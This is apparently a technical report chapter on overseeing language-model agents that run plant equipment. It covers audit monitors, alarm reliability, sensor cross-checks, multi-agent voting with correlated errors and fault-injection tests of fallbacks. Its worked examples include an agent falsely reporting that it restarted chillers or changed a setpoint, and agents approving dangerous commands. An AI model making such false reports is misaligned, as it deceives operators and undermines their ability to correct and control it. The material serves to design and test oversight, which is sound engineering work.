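A mass balance applies the same logic to flows. In the Korean plant, dried air leaves the rotor and splits into two streams. If meters showed 420 kg an hour leaving the rotor but only 280 kg and 100 kg in the two streams (invented figures), 40 kg an hour would be unaccounted for, because of a leak or a faulty meter.

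The monitor needs a tolerance because no instrument is exact. If normal measurement errors in the server room add up to about 4 kW, an alarm threshold of 12 kW will rarely cause false alarms. It would catch an error of about 0.7 °C in the water's temperature rise (12 ÷ 16.8). But it would miss the slowly drifting room thermometer, because a false change of 0.1 °C a day creates an apparent imbalance of only 0.014 kW.

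Joo and Kim's description of their plant contains two consistency checks and links each calculated quantity to the assumptions behind it. For example, two assumptions about flow sensors affect six quantities. If one flow sensor fails, several checks may fail together, and the monitor should count these failures as one fault rather than as independent evidence. Joo and Kim have not yet tested whether these calculations help an agent.

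### Comparing sensors

Additional thermometers can reveal the drift that the heat balance misses. Identifying the faulty one takes three, as with an aircraft's navigation units, and the monitor can then use the middle value. If they read 24.1, 24.0 and 22.6 °C, the monitor uses 24.0 °C and flags the third thermometer. Many servers already measure the temperature of the air they draw in, so the extra readings may cost nothing.

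If the monitor flags any thermometer that differs from the middle value by 1 °C, it will take ten days to catch a drift of 0.1 °C a day. By then, a thermostat that relies on the drifting thermometer will have let the room warm to 25 °C. The engineer would also have to lower the takeover temperature by one degree. If the PLC controls the room with the middle value instead, one drifting thermometer has almost no effect.

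Sensors of the same type can all be wrong for the same reason. Relative-humidity sensors in the Korean plant are unreliable below about 5% humidity, where the plant mostly operates, so its operating rules give priority to dew-point sensors. Three humidity sensors might agree in that range and still mislead the monitor. One of the dew-point sensors also reads high, and the staff do not use it for judgements. Without that information, the monitor would raise the same alarm every day.

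A stuck sensor can also give plausible readings. A return-air humidity reading that stayed at 0% once set off a cascade of shutdowns in the plant. The plant makes extremely dry air, so 0% does not stand out there as it would in an office, where a range check would reject it. The monitor could compare the reading with that of a dew-point sensor in the same air stream, or flag any reading that has not changed for an hour.

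### What repeated answers and confidence scores reveal

Asking an agent the same question several times shows how stable its answer is, which a single attempt cannot show. In Joo and Kim's case of the rotor that stopped outside its schedule, GLM-5.2 avoided the tempting misdiagnosis in three of five attempts with the basic measurement labels and in four of five with the explanatory text.

Disagreement among an agent's answers is a good reason to delay a risky action. If the agent approves a chiller stop in only three of five answers, the PLC can leave the chillers running or refer the decision to an operator. Every answer has to use the same readings. Otherwise, a change in the room could explain the disagreement.

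Contradictory answers show that at least one is wrong, but matching answers are weaker evidence that an agent is reliable. If its errors are independent, an agent that approves a dangerous stop 5% of the time will give five safe answers in a row 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Following the majority of five answers would reduce that error rate from 5% to about 0.1%, but it doesn't help when the agent misunderstands the situation in the same way each time.

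The Korean tests suggest that such shared misunderstandings are common. With the basic measurement labels, agents avoided the tempting misjudgement in every completed trial of four tasks, but their average across all nine tasks was only 60.5%. If each task has equal weight, this implies that they made the misjudgement about 70% of the time in the other five. At that rate, a majority vote of five answers would be wrong about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single answer.

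A confidence score is useful only if it has been tested against results. Google's 2018 cooling system discarded actions with low confidence, which is sensible if low-confidence predictions are wrong more often. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 200 forecasts and 150 of them come true. Forecasts it rates at 90% are then right 75% of the time, and an engineer can correct for that as long as conditions stay similar. A drifting thermometer changes the conditions, but its readings look normal, so the agent may report high confidence and its answers may all agree while the room is three degrees too warm.

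### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1% of an agent's turns contain an inconsistency, and a monitor catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other turns. Out of 10,000 turns, the monitor would flag 90 of the 100 inconsistent turns and 495 of the 9,900 consistent ones.

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Only about one alarm in seven is correct. An agent that takes a turn every five minutes would cause about 17 alarms a day, 14 of them false. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, operators would spend almost an hour and a half a day on them, and would probably soon stop checking them carefully.

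| Change to the monitor | Inconsistent turns caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 15% |
| It catches every inconsistency | 100% | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 0.5% of consistent turns instead of 5% | 90% | 65% |
| It raises an alarm only if a second, independent check with the same error rates agrees | 81% | 77% |

Consistent turns are much more common than inconsistent ones, so reducing false flags improves the reliability of alarms far more than catching the last few inconsistencies. Requiring a second check to confirm each flag also works well, but it misses more real cases, and the two checks must not share a source of error. If both use the same thermometer, a fault in it can set off both, so the second adds almost nothing.

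As the agent becomes more consistent, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If 40% of turns were inconsistent, 92% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct, but fewer than 2% would be correct if a better model reduced inconsistencies to 0.1% of turns. An engineer who tunes the monitor during an early trial therefore has to recalculate its thresholds when a new model arrives.

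### When a mismatch should remove the agent

The monitor's response should depend on how reliable the evidence is and what could happen if nobody reacts.

| Mismatch | Response |
|---|---|
| A sentence in a report lacks support, but no action depends on it | Record it for review |
| The agent reports a setpoint change that the PLC never received | Raise an alarm, and remove the agent after a second case on the same day |
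| The agent reports restarting the chillers, but they are still off | Remove the agent immediately |
| A command contradicts the agent's own forecast | Refuse the command, and remove the agent if it repeats the contradiction |
| A setpoint changes although neither the agent nor an operator sent a command | Raise an alarm and block remote changes until someone finds the source |
| Thermometers disagree | Raise an alarm, control the room with the middle value and stop the agent from switching chillers off |

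A false report of a chiller restart justifies removing the agent from control immediately, because the room is warming. Suppose the agent stops the chillers at 24 °C and claims five minutes later to have restarted them. The monitor waits 30 seconds for a restart command, then gives control to the thermostat, which restores cooling 6.5 minutes after taking over. The room peaks at 30 °C. Without the monitor, the PLC would not switch to the thermostat until the room reached the takeover temperature, nine minutes after the chillers stopped, and the room would peak at 31.75 °C.

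Switching from the agent to a thermostat may not help when a thermometer is faulty, because the thermostat may use the same reading. Stopping the equipment may not be the right response either, because slowing or stopping one machine can affect other parts of production, as Elektroniktidningen points out. A sawmill that doubts its humidity sensor might do better to have someone measure the timber's moisture by hand before deciding whether to stop the dryer.

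The monitor can also crash, and an operator could mistake the lack of alerts for a sign that there are no contradictions. The monitor should therefore send the PLC its own heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops, the PLC can keep the present setpoint but reject any new request to switch off a chiller until the monitor is running again.

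## Is a command safer when several agents must agree on it?

An audit monitor finds most false reports only after the agent has acted. Cross-verification adds a check beforehand by having the PLC carry out a command only if two or more separate agents or checkers accept it. In the server room, for example, a second agent could review every request to stop the chillers. The added safety depends partly on the voting rule, but mostly on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

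### What each voting rule does

Suppose each agent wrongly approves 1% of dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If both of two agents must approve, a dangerous command passes only when both are wrong:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

But a good command fails if either agent refuses it, so this rule blocks more good commands than a single agent would:

1 − 0.98² = 3.96%

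If two of three agents must approve, a dangerous command passes when exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With 2% in the same formula, this rule refuses about 0.12% of good commands. The last column of the table assumes 288 good commands a day, one every five minutes.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous commands approved | Good commands refused | Refusals a day |
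|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1% | 2% | 5.8 |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.04% | 0.1 |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 3.96% | 11.4 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.3 |
| All of three | 0.0001% | 5.88% | 16.9 |

Requiring two of three agents to agree works well for both preventing wrong commands and allowing necessary ones, but it requires a third agent. A plant can also use different rules for different commands. For example, stopping a chiller could require approval from both of two agents, while restarting it could require approval from either one, because wrongly refusing a restart lets the room warm, while an unnecessary restart mostly wastes electricity.

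*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes that several different AI modules vote on each action. In one of its examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person. The fifth is outvoted, so the car drives on. If the fifth module is right even once in a thousand such cases, braking every time is probably the better policy.

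Their proposal also needs more voters than the table suggests. A component with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, including sending different answers to different recipients. If the modules must agree by exchanging messages, tolerating f such faults takes 3f + 1 modules, or four for a single fault. A PLC that receives every vote directly and counts them itself needs only three for a single fault, because no agent can then tell the others something different from what it tells the PLC.

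Votes are easy to count when the answer is yes or no. But if two agents each choose a setpoint, they may pick 24.5 °C and 25 °C, which would count as different votes even though both are fine. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a short list of possible actions, or letting one module propose an action that the others accept or reject.

### When errors have a common cause

The 0.01% figure holds only if the agents err independently. Two agents that read the same misleading maintenance note may both approve the same dangerous command, which is a common-cause failure.

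Let p be the chance that an agent wrongly approves a dangerous command, and β the share of those errors that come from a cause affecting both agents. The common cause then occurs with probability βp, and both agents are wrong. The rest of each agent's errors, (1 − β)p, are independent and coincide only by chance. Together:

both wrong ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the probability that both agents fail is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.11%. Adding the second agent therefore reduces the failure probability about ninefold, rather than the hundredfold expected if the agents failed independently. With β = 60%, the probability is 0.006 + 0.004² ≈ 0.60%, less than a twofold reduction.

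Dividing p by that formula gives the gain:

gain ≈ 1 ÷ (β + (1 − β)²p)

Adding agents with the same weakness can improve safety by a factor of at most 1 ÷ β, where β is the fraction of errors that have a common cause. If β is 10%, safety can improve at most tenfold, no matter how many of these agents are added.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Dangerous, both of two | Dangerous, two of three | Good refused, both of two | Good refused, two of three |
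|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3.96% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.12% | 3.76% | 0.30% |
| 60% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 2.77% | 1.22% |

At 60%, the two rules are equally bad at stopping dangerous commands, and two of three loses much of its advantage on good ones.

If an agent makes 288 decisions a day and 0.1% of them are dangerous, as in the example at the start, it issues about 105 dangerous commands a year. A single checker would wrongly approve roughly one of them each year. Two checkers that err independently would let one through every 95 years. If 10% of each checker's errors had a cause shared with the other, they would let one through every nine years, and if 60% did, every 19 months.

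### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

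Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 joint failures, a tenth as many.

The faults behind this were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Using programmers from two universities did not help, since every common fault the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both.

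Their results also show why a partner's own reliability can be a poor guide. Program 25 failed 97 times. Program 8 failed 323 times, and 94 of those failures were on the same tests as program 25's. Program 6 failed 1,149 times, but never on the same test as program 25. It would have been the better partner for catching program 25's mistakes, although it was the less reliable program and would have caused more false alarms. (Some programs that failed together may have given different wrong outputs, which a comparison would still catch.)

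Knight and Leveson used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they warned that the result might not extend to other software. They concluded that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accuses some critics of misdescribing their work.

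A company can't settle the question for its own system with a small test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent where the required reliability is extremely high. The server room's target is more modest, but to show with 95% confidence that a pair wrongly approves fewer than 0.01% of dangerous commands, an engineer would still need about 30,000 dangerous test commands without a single joint error.

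### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models learn from overlapping text through similar training methods, so they probably share errors. Researchers have measured these shared errors mainly by using models as judges, a role close to that of a checking agent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a question. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 91–93% of the time on a standard set of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. They were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

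For two judges with the same error rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each judge has an error rate of 8%, both are wrong 0.64% of the time when their errors are independent, but about 4.8% of the time when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.56. Requiring both judges to agree would therefore reduce wrong approvals from 8% to about 4.8%, a factor of 1.7. When errors are rare, ρ has nearly the same effect in this formula as β has in the one above, so these judges resemble the 60% case much more than the 10% case. Nobody has shown that the correlation is the same for commands to machinery, where errors may be rarer and different in kind.

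Using a second model from another company made little difference. On the same test, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between three Google models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small, freely downloadable one, but the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. If one of them were paired with a judge that errs 8% of the time, both would be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two strong judges, but at least one would be wrong in about 38% of cases, compared with 11%. In a plant, many of those cases would be refusals of good commands.

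Adding more judges has limited value too. The number of independent votes that n correlated judges are worth is approximately

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and five of them were equivalent to about 2.0. The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best single model did better than the panel.

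Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Some of the models' errors are debatable, because people often disagree about such sentences and Kohli took the most common answer of 100 people as correct. A question such as whether a valve is open has a clearer answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. This figure is not β, because it leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong. In a yes-or-no vote, two wrong answers are always the same. More important for a plant, the study found that more accurate models had more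 similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As agents improve, each will make fewer mistakes, but a second agent may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Some pairs of models are still less prone to shared errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed texts from 38 models in pairs. Two texts that share many patterns compress into less space together than two unrelated texts do. After a correction for character frequency, the models with the least similar texts shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as those with the most similar texts. The relationship was modest, so an engineer could use the measure to shortlist pairs, but not to prove that a pair is independent.

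Testing the agents directly on the plant's own commands is more informative. An engineer could give both agents 1,000 dangerous commands and count how many each approves. If each approves ten, and six of the ten are the same commands, the common-cause share is probably nearer 60% than 10%. Ten errors per agent are too few for a precise estimate, but they would rule out a hundredfold gain from requiring both agents to agree.

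### Missing information defeats every vote

All of these measurements assume that the agents have the information they need. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested what happens when they don't. The researchers wrote 15 pairs of cases and gave them to four fairly small models. Each pair had one command and two machine states that required opposite answers. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable while a protective light beam in front of the machine is clear, but dangerous when someone has interrupted the beam.

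When the models received only the command, none could reliably tell the safe case from the dangerous one. Mistral 7B approved everything and Mistral Small 24B refused everything. Requiring both to approve would keep the machine from ever running, while requiring only one approval would let it run with a person in the beam. Adding the safety rules to the prompt didn't help, because the models still had no information about the beam.

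The paper proves that no decision based on the command text alone can be right in both states. The same must hold for a vote, because even a thousand agents can't distinguish the two states if they receive identical text in both. Random answers don't help either, since on average they are right in only one of the two states.

Once the researchers added the machine's state, Mistral Small answered 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, Qwen 14B got 11, Mistral 7B got four and Llama 8B got none. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15, which was nearly guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers. The researchers ran no commands on a machine, and 15 pairs are too few to rank the models, but the results do show that an engineer should check what information each voter receives before counting votes.

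Wrong information has the same effect as missing information. A faulty thermometer that gives the command gate a wrong reading also gives it to every voter that relies on that thermometer, so the sensor checks described above have to come before the vote.

### Other sensors and other methods

The second opinion doesn't have to come from a language model.

| Second checker | Errors it can catch | What it still shares with the agent |
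|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Random slips | The model's misunderstandings, the readings and the documents |
| Another company's model | Some misunderstandings | Many difficult cases, the readings and the documents |
| The same model with a separate thermometer | A faulty sensor | The model's misunderstandings |
| A simulation | Harmful results that the simulation covers | The starting readings |
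| Fixed rules | Any command that breaks a written rule | The readings |

A crude check can add as much safety as a good model if its errors are different. Suppose a rule checker misses 10% of dangerous commands because nobody has written a rule for them, and an agent wrongly approves 1%. If their errors are independent, the two together let through 0.1%. Replacing the rule checker with a second agent that also wrongly approves 1%, but shares 10% of its errors with the first, would let through 0.11%. The rule checker also needs less computing power and gives the same answer every time. However, its misses may not be fully independent of the agent's, since an unusual situation can be both hard for a model and absent from the rules.

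*OperAItor* (2026) sets up a comparison of these methods. A language model operates a simulated chemical process, and one of five checks determines whether each action goes ahead: a test of whether the control system can execute the action, a review by another language model, a prediction by a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the process), a set of fixed rules, or the rules combined with a projection of the consequences. The ordinary controllers and protective interlocks stay active throughout. The paper points out that an action can be executable and within its permitted range but still push the process toward a shutdown.

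Neither *OperAItor* nor deVadoss and Artzt report a trial in which several language models must agree before a real machine moves. *OperAItor* uses a simulated process and one reviewing model, while deVadoss and Artzt report no experiment.

When a system combines agents and rules, the rules should have a veto, not just a vote. Otherwise, two agents with the same misunderstanding could outvote a rule that forbids stopping every chiller. *ADMITBench* follows this principle in scoring industrial advice. A recommendation that fails a mandatory check gets no overall score, so a good explanation or a correct diagnosis cannot compensate for the failure.

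### Checking proposals against the piping diagram

A piping and instrumentation diagram shows every vessel, pipe, valve and sensor in a plant and how they connect. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, uses it as the independent source of evidence in a four-layer design. The language model works only in a monitoring layer, where it can read data and propose actions but not carry them out. Separate deterministic agents verify and execute the proposals. (Schall calls them agents, although they contain no AI model.)

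The verification software treats the diagram as a network and follows its connections. It asks four questions about each proposal:

1. Does the tag exist? A model may invent a plausible valve number.
2. Can the control system operate the device? A thermometer has a tag, but nobody can open or close it.
3. Does the proposal fit the device's fail state, the position it takes when it loses power or air?
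4. What lies downstream? Closing a valve can starve a pump or a cooling jacket several pipes away.

A separate list of forbidden actions for each plant covers dangers that the diagram doesn't show.

Schall tested the design on five synthetic scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used since 1993. The checks caught all 43 deliberately faulty proposals he submitted. In another 50 runs, a language model proposed unsafe actions 10% to 70% of the time, depending on the scenario, and the checks stopped every unsafe action in the categories they covered.

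As with the motor checks at the Advanced Photon Source, a perfect score confirms only that the software enforces its written rules. A valve installed in the wrong pipe would still look correct on the diagram. But the diagram comes from the plant's engineers, so it is independent of the model's training. A second model with the same weakness would add little protection when the first is unsafe in up to 70% of runs.

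### Command and monitor computers in aircraft

Aircraft have used paired computers for decades. In a command-and-monitor pair, one computer calculates the position of a control surface and sends it to the actuator. The other makes its own calculation from the same flight data and compares the results. If they differ too much for too long, the pair disconnects and another pair takes over. Airbus uses such pairs in its fly-by-wire airliners, along with different types of computer and separately written software, so that a single design error is less likely to disable them all.

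An early example is the Airbus A310, where two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that help the aircraft fly slowly. According to Knight and Leveson, if the programs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay. The delay kept momentary differences between the two unsynchronised computers from disconnecting the system unnecessarily. Comparing the programs could not show which one was wrong, but this wasn't necessary because the crew had procedures for landing without the system.

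The server room could copy this arrangement, with the thermostat in place of the backup procedures, but the comparison would be less sensitive. Two aircraft programs calculate the same quantity from the same specification, so even a small difference indicates a fault, but two language models may choose equally justified setpoints half a degree apart. The engineer therefore has to set a wider threshold, which lets smaller errors go unnoticed.

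The Space Shuttle dealt with common causes differently. Four computers ran in step and could vote out one that disagreed, as deVadoss and Artzt note, and a fifth, independent computer stood by as a backup. Voting could not have detected a fault that affected all four in the same way, so only the fifth computer could have helped.

### Two processors that protect people from a robot

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot safety system that uses two identical, inexpensive processor boards for redundancy. On each board, an image-recognition model detects people in the camera picture, and ordinary software calculates their distance from the robot. The robot slows down when someone comes near and stops when someone enters the inner zone.

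The language model is not involved while the robot runs. During the design stage, it helped the researchers turn the text of a machine-safety standard into a formula that engineers could check:

distance ≥ approach speed × response time + 1.5 × braking distance

The average time from camera to safety signal over 10,000 cycles was 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene, and the longest was 58 milliseconds. Suppose a person and the robot approach each other at two metres a second and the robot needs 20 cm to brake. The zone in this example has to extend at least 2 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.42 metres.

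The boards work independently and don't wait for a vote, because synchronising them would make the response time less predictable. Instead, each checks the other's heartbeat and measures its voltages. The researchers deliberately caused four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Lost heartbeat | 52 milliseconds | 40 seconds |
| AI processor hangs | 2 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
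| Supply voltage drops | 38 milliseconds | 40 seconds |
| Sensor fault | 2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The other board continues to protect people while its partner restarts, but it has no backup for those 40 seconds. The two-second wait for a sensor fault is meant to avoid false alarms from brief disturbances. In that time, a person and a robot approaching each other at a combined two metres a second would get four metres closer. Safety then depends on the other board still receiving a good picture, so the two boards should not share a camera.

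Two identical boards protect well against random hardware faults, which rarely strike both at once, but much less well against recognition mistakes, because two copies of a model will probably both miss a worker who is half hidden behind a cabinet. Huang and colleagues tested a scene with a partly hidden worker but report response times for it, not how often the system missed the person. They describe the design as a path toward the standard's requirements and do not claim certification.

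### What to do when agents disagree

A disagreement had a fixed result in the A310 and in Sweden's railways. Knight and Leveson describe a system in the Gothenburg area that switched the signals to red if its two programs gave different answers. Red is a reasonable default because a stationary train is usually safe. The equivalent in the server room is to leave the chillers running when the agents disagree about stopping them.

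A single disagreement shouldn't remove the agents from control, because agents that are working properly disagree regularly. If each independently refuses 2% of good commands, the two will disagree on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 3.9% of them, or about 11 a day. Thirty in a day would suggest that something has changed, such as an update to one of the models. A day with none would also be suspicious, because independent agents with these error rates would go a day without disagreeing only about once in 100,000 days. It is more likely that they share their errors or that one is repeating the other's answers.

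With three agents, the PLC can also detect which one is repeatedly outvoted. deVadoss and Artzt suggest isolating or restarting such an agent. Until it returns, the two remaining agents must both agree, and wrongful refusals rise from one every three days to 11 a day. An operator who doesn't expect this may think that the remaining agents have failed as well. An outvoted agent isn't necessarily faulty, because it may be the only one with a working thermometer. The PLC should record the readings behind each vote so that an engineer can see why the agents disagreed.

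### The delay that voting adds

A vote takes as long as the slowest answer it needs. Suppose each agent answers within 40 seconds 95% of the time, independently of the others. If there are two agents and both must answer, they will both do so within 40 seconds in 0.95² ≈ 90% of votes. With three agents, the PLC can act on the first two matching votes, and at least two agents will answer within 40 seconds in 99% of votes. If all three use the same cloud provider, however, heavy demand slows them all at once and the third agent adds little.

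Waiting for agents to agree on a chiller stop is harmless, since the room stays cool while they decide. But a restart should never have to wait for a second vote. If an agent doesn't answer by the deadline, the PLC should count the missing answer as a refusal when the command reduces cooling and ignore it when the command restores cooling.

The agents must also base their votes on readings from the same moment. If one reads 25.9 °C and the other reads 26.1 °C twenty seconds later, a 26 °C limit gives opposite answers although neither agent has made a mistake. The PLC sends a counter with its readings, and requiring both votes to include the same counter number prevents this. deVadoss and Artzt describe a stricter version, in which every module processes the same input and waits for agreement before moving to the next. They acknowledge that this adds delay.

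### Agents that see each other's answers

It seems efficient to show the second agent what the first decided and why. But an agent that receives a confident explanation may accept it without checking, and its vote then adds nothing. Suppose the second agent simply repeats the first one's answer in 30% of cases and judges for itself in the rest. Dangerous approvals then rise from 0.01% to

0.01 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.31%

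The gain from the second agent shrinks from a hundredfold to about threefold, even if the two models share no errors. deVadoss and Artzt therefore recommend isolating the modules, so that a faulty one can affect the result only through its own vote.

Complete isolation also has a drawback, because one agent may have information the other lacks. If one refuses a chiller stop after reading that a backup unit is under repair, the other should get that information too. A simple compromise is for the PLC to collect both votes before either agent sees the other's. The agents can then exchange reasons, but the PLC lets them change an approval to a refusal and never the reverse. A persuasive but mistaken argument can therefore delay an energy saving, but it cannot lead the other agent to approve a chiller stop it had refused.

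## How is the fallback tested, and what do standards and authorities require?

A correctly designed heartbeat timer can still fail in use if somebody swaps two wires or types 1,850 seconds instead of 185. The surest way to find such mistakes is fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and checking that the equipment reaches its safe state in time. Published trials of language-model agents are little help in finding these mistakes, because most never used their fallback.

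### A fault-injection plan

For the server room, the plan could contain seven tests, with time limits taken from the designs described above.

| Fault | Expected response | Time allowed | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug the agent's network cable just after "chillers off" | The PLC sets the latch, cancels the agent's commands and starts the chillers | 185 seconds to detect, 9.6 minutes until cooling returns | PLC log, motor currents, room temperature |
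| Freeze the agent's decisions just after "chillers off", but keep its heartbeat running | The decision deadline expires and the thermostat takes over | 8 minutes to detect, 14.5 minutes until cooling returns | Number of the last decision, time of takeover |
| Replay a recorded "chillers off" after the connection returns | The PLC rejects the old sequence or session number | Before any output changes | The rejection and its reason, motor currents |
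| Hold one thermometer's reading at 24 °C while the room warms | The monitor flags it, and the PLC uses the middle value and refuses chiller stops | 2 minutes, if the room warms by 0.5 °C a minute | Readings from all three thermometers |
| Request a setpoint of 35 °C | The gate refuses, and the setpoint stays at 24 °C | Before the gate writes anything | Gate log, value read back from the PLC |
| Kill the audit monitor, then request a chiller stop | The PLC raises an alarm and refuses the stop | 3 minutes | The PLC's record of the lost heartbeat and the refusal |
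| Make one agent approve a chiller stop and the other refuse it | The chillers keep running and the agents stay in control | 40 seconds, the voting deadline | Both votes and the readings behind them |

The engineer should write down the limits before the test, because someone who has already seen a result of 12 minutes may find it acceptable.

The tester should repeat the fault in each row at different moments and in different operating modes, because a single attempt can miss an error. Suppose somebody has set the heartbeat timer to 240 seconds by mistake. If the tester pulls the cable just before a heartbeat is due, the timer has already been running for 60 seconds and expires 180 seconds later, which is within the limit. Pulling the cable just after a heartbeat would expose the error. One operating mode to test, for example, is with one chiller under repair, when the fallback has to start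 the other three and leave that one alone.

Few failures are as complete as an unplugged cable. A damaged cable may lose half the messages or deliver them 40 seconds late, so the test plan needs some partial faults. It also needs combinations of faults. Seven faults make 21 pairs, and the most useful pairs to test are those with a plausible common cause, such as a failed network switch that cuts off both the agent and the audit monitor.

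Finally, the plan should include a week or two of ordinary operation without injected faults to check for unnecessary trips, because a fallback that tripped every hour would still pass most of the tests in the table.

### From simulation to the live plant

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to test first on infrastructure built for testing, then on realistic non-production systems, and to use the production plant only after sufficient testing elsewhere.

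Testing starts in a simulation, where the room can reach 40 °C without harming a server. The simulation doesn't need a real language model, because the fallback has to work whatever the agent does. A short script that stops responding, repeats itself or requests 35 °C at set times runs faster than a model and produces the same faults in every test.

But a simulation depends on its author's assumptions. If the author assumed that the chillers restore cooling after six minutes and the real ones need ten, running the simulation more times won't reveal the error.

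On the test bench, the engineer connects the real PLC, command gate and network equipment to a computer that imitates the thermometers and chillers. This arrangement, called hardware in the loop, exposes faults such as a slow network switch or a tag that points to the wrong chiller. The tests run in real time, so 200 tests of 20 minutes each take almost three days. CISA notes that virtual controllers, software copies of the hardware, can speed up testing where physical effects don't matter.

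Only a test on the live plant can show whether the chillers start, and that test needs a separate way to restore cooling if the fallback fails. In the cable test, the first chiller should start after about 3.6 minutes. If none is running after four minutes, a technician standing beside the manual start button can press it within 30 seconds. Cooling then returns 10.5 minutes after the stop command, and the room peaks at 29.25 °C. Without the technician, the same failed test could destroy the servers.

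A sensible engineer runs this test on a cool night with few users, when the room warms more slowly than it would in the worst case. If it warms by only 0.3 °C a minute, the temperature peaks at 26.9 °C in a successful test, while the same response under the usual worst-case load would let it reach 28.8 °C. The engineer should therefore judge the test by the measured times and recalculate the peak temperature for the worst-case load.

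After any change to the fallback, its wiring or its settings, the company has to repeat the tests that the change could affect. A new version of the language model does not require retesting the fallback, as long as the fallback shares nothing with the agent. This saves considerable work, since a provider may update its model several times a year. The fallback may still take over more often with the new model, so the company has to keep counting takeovers.

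### What 200 successful tests prove

Suppose the fallback passes 200 tests in a row. If its true chance of failing were p, the chance of 200 passes would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The engineer can then say with 95% confidence that the fallback fails in at most about 1.5% of such cases. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

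If one of the 200 tests fails, the limit rises to about 2.4%. The engineer can't repair the fault and then drop that failure from the count, because the repaired fallback is a different system and its count starts at zero.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the failures that will happen in service. Pulling the same cable 200 times under the same conditions is closer to one independent test than 200. The Advanced Photon Source's 200 motor-command trials came from only 50 scenarios, and 50 independent passes would support an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate. Passing 200 disconnection tests also doesn't show that the fallback would work with a stuck thermometer.

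### Safeguards that nobody uses

A safeguard that operates only in an emergency can break without anyone noticing, whereas a chiller that breaks in normal use is noticed because the room warms. In the server room's staged fallback, a separate thermometer switches on every chiller at 28 °C. If the relay behind it sticks, there is no sign of the fault until the room reaches that temperature.

Suppose this safeguard, from thermometer to chillers, develops one such undetected failure every 50 years on average. The chance of a failure in any one year is then about 2%. With yearly tests, a failure stays hidden for half a year on average, so the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the safeguard doesn't work when the room needs it, is

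0.02 per year × 1 year ÷ 2 = 0.01

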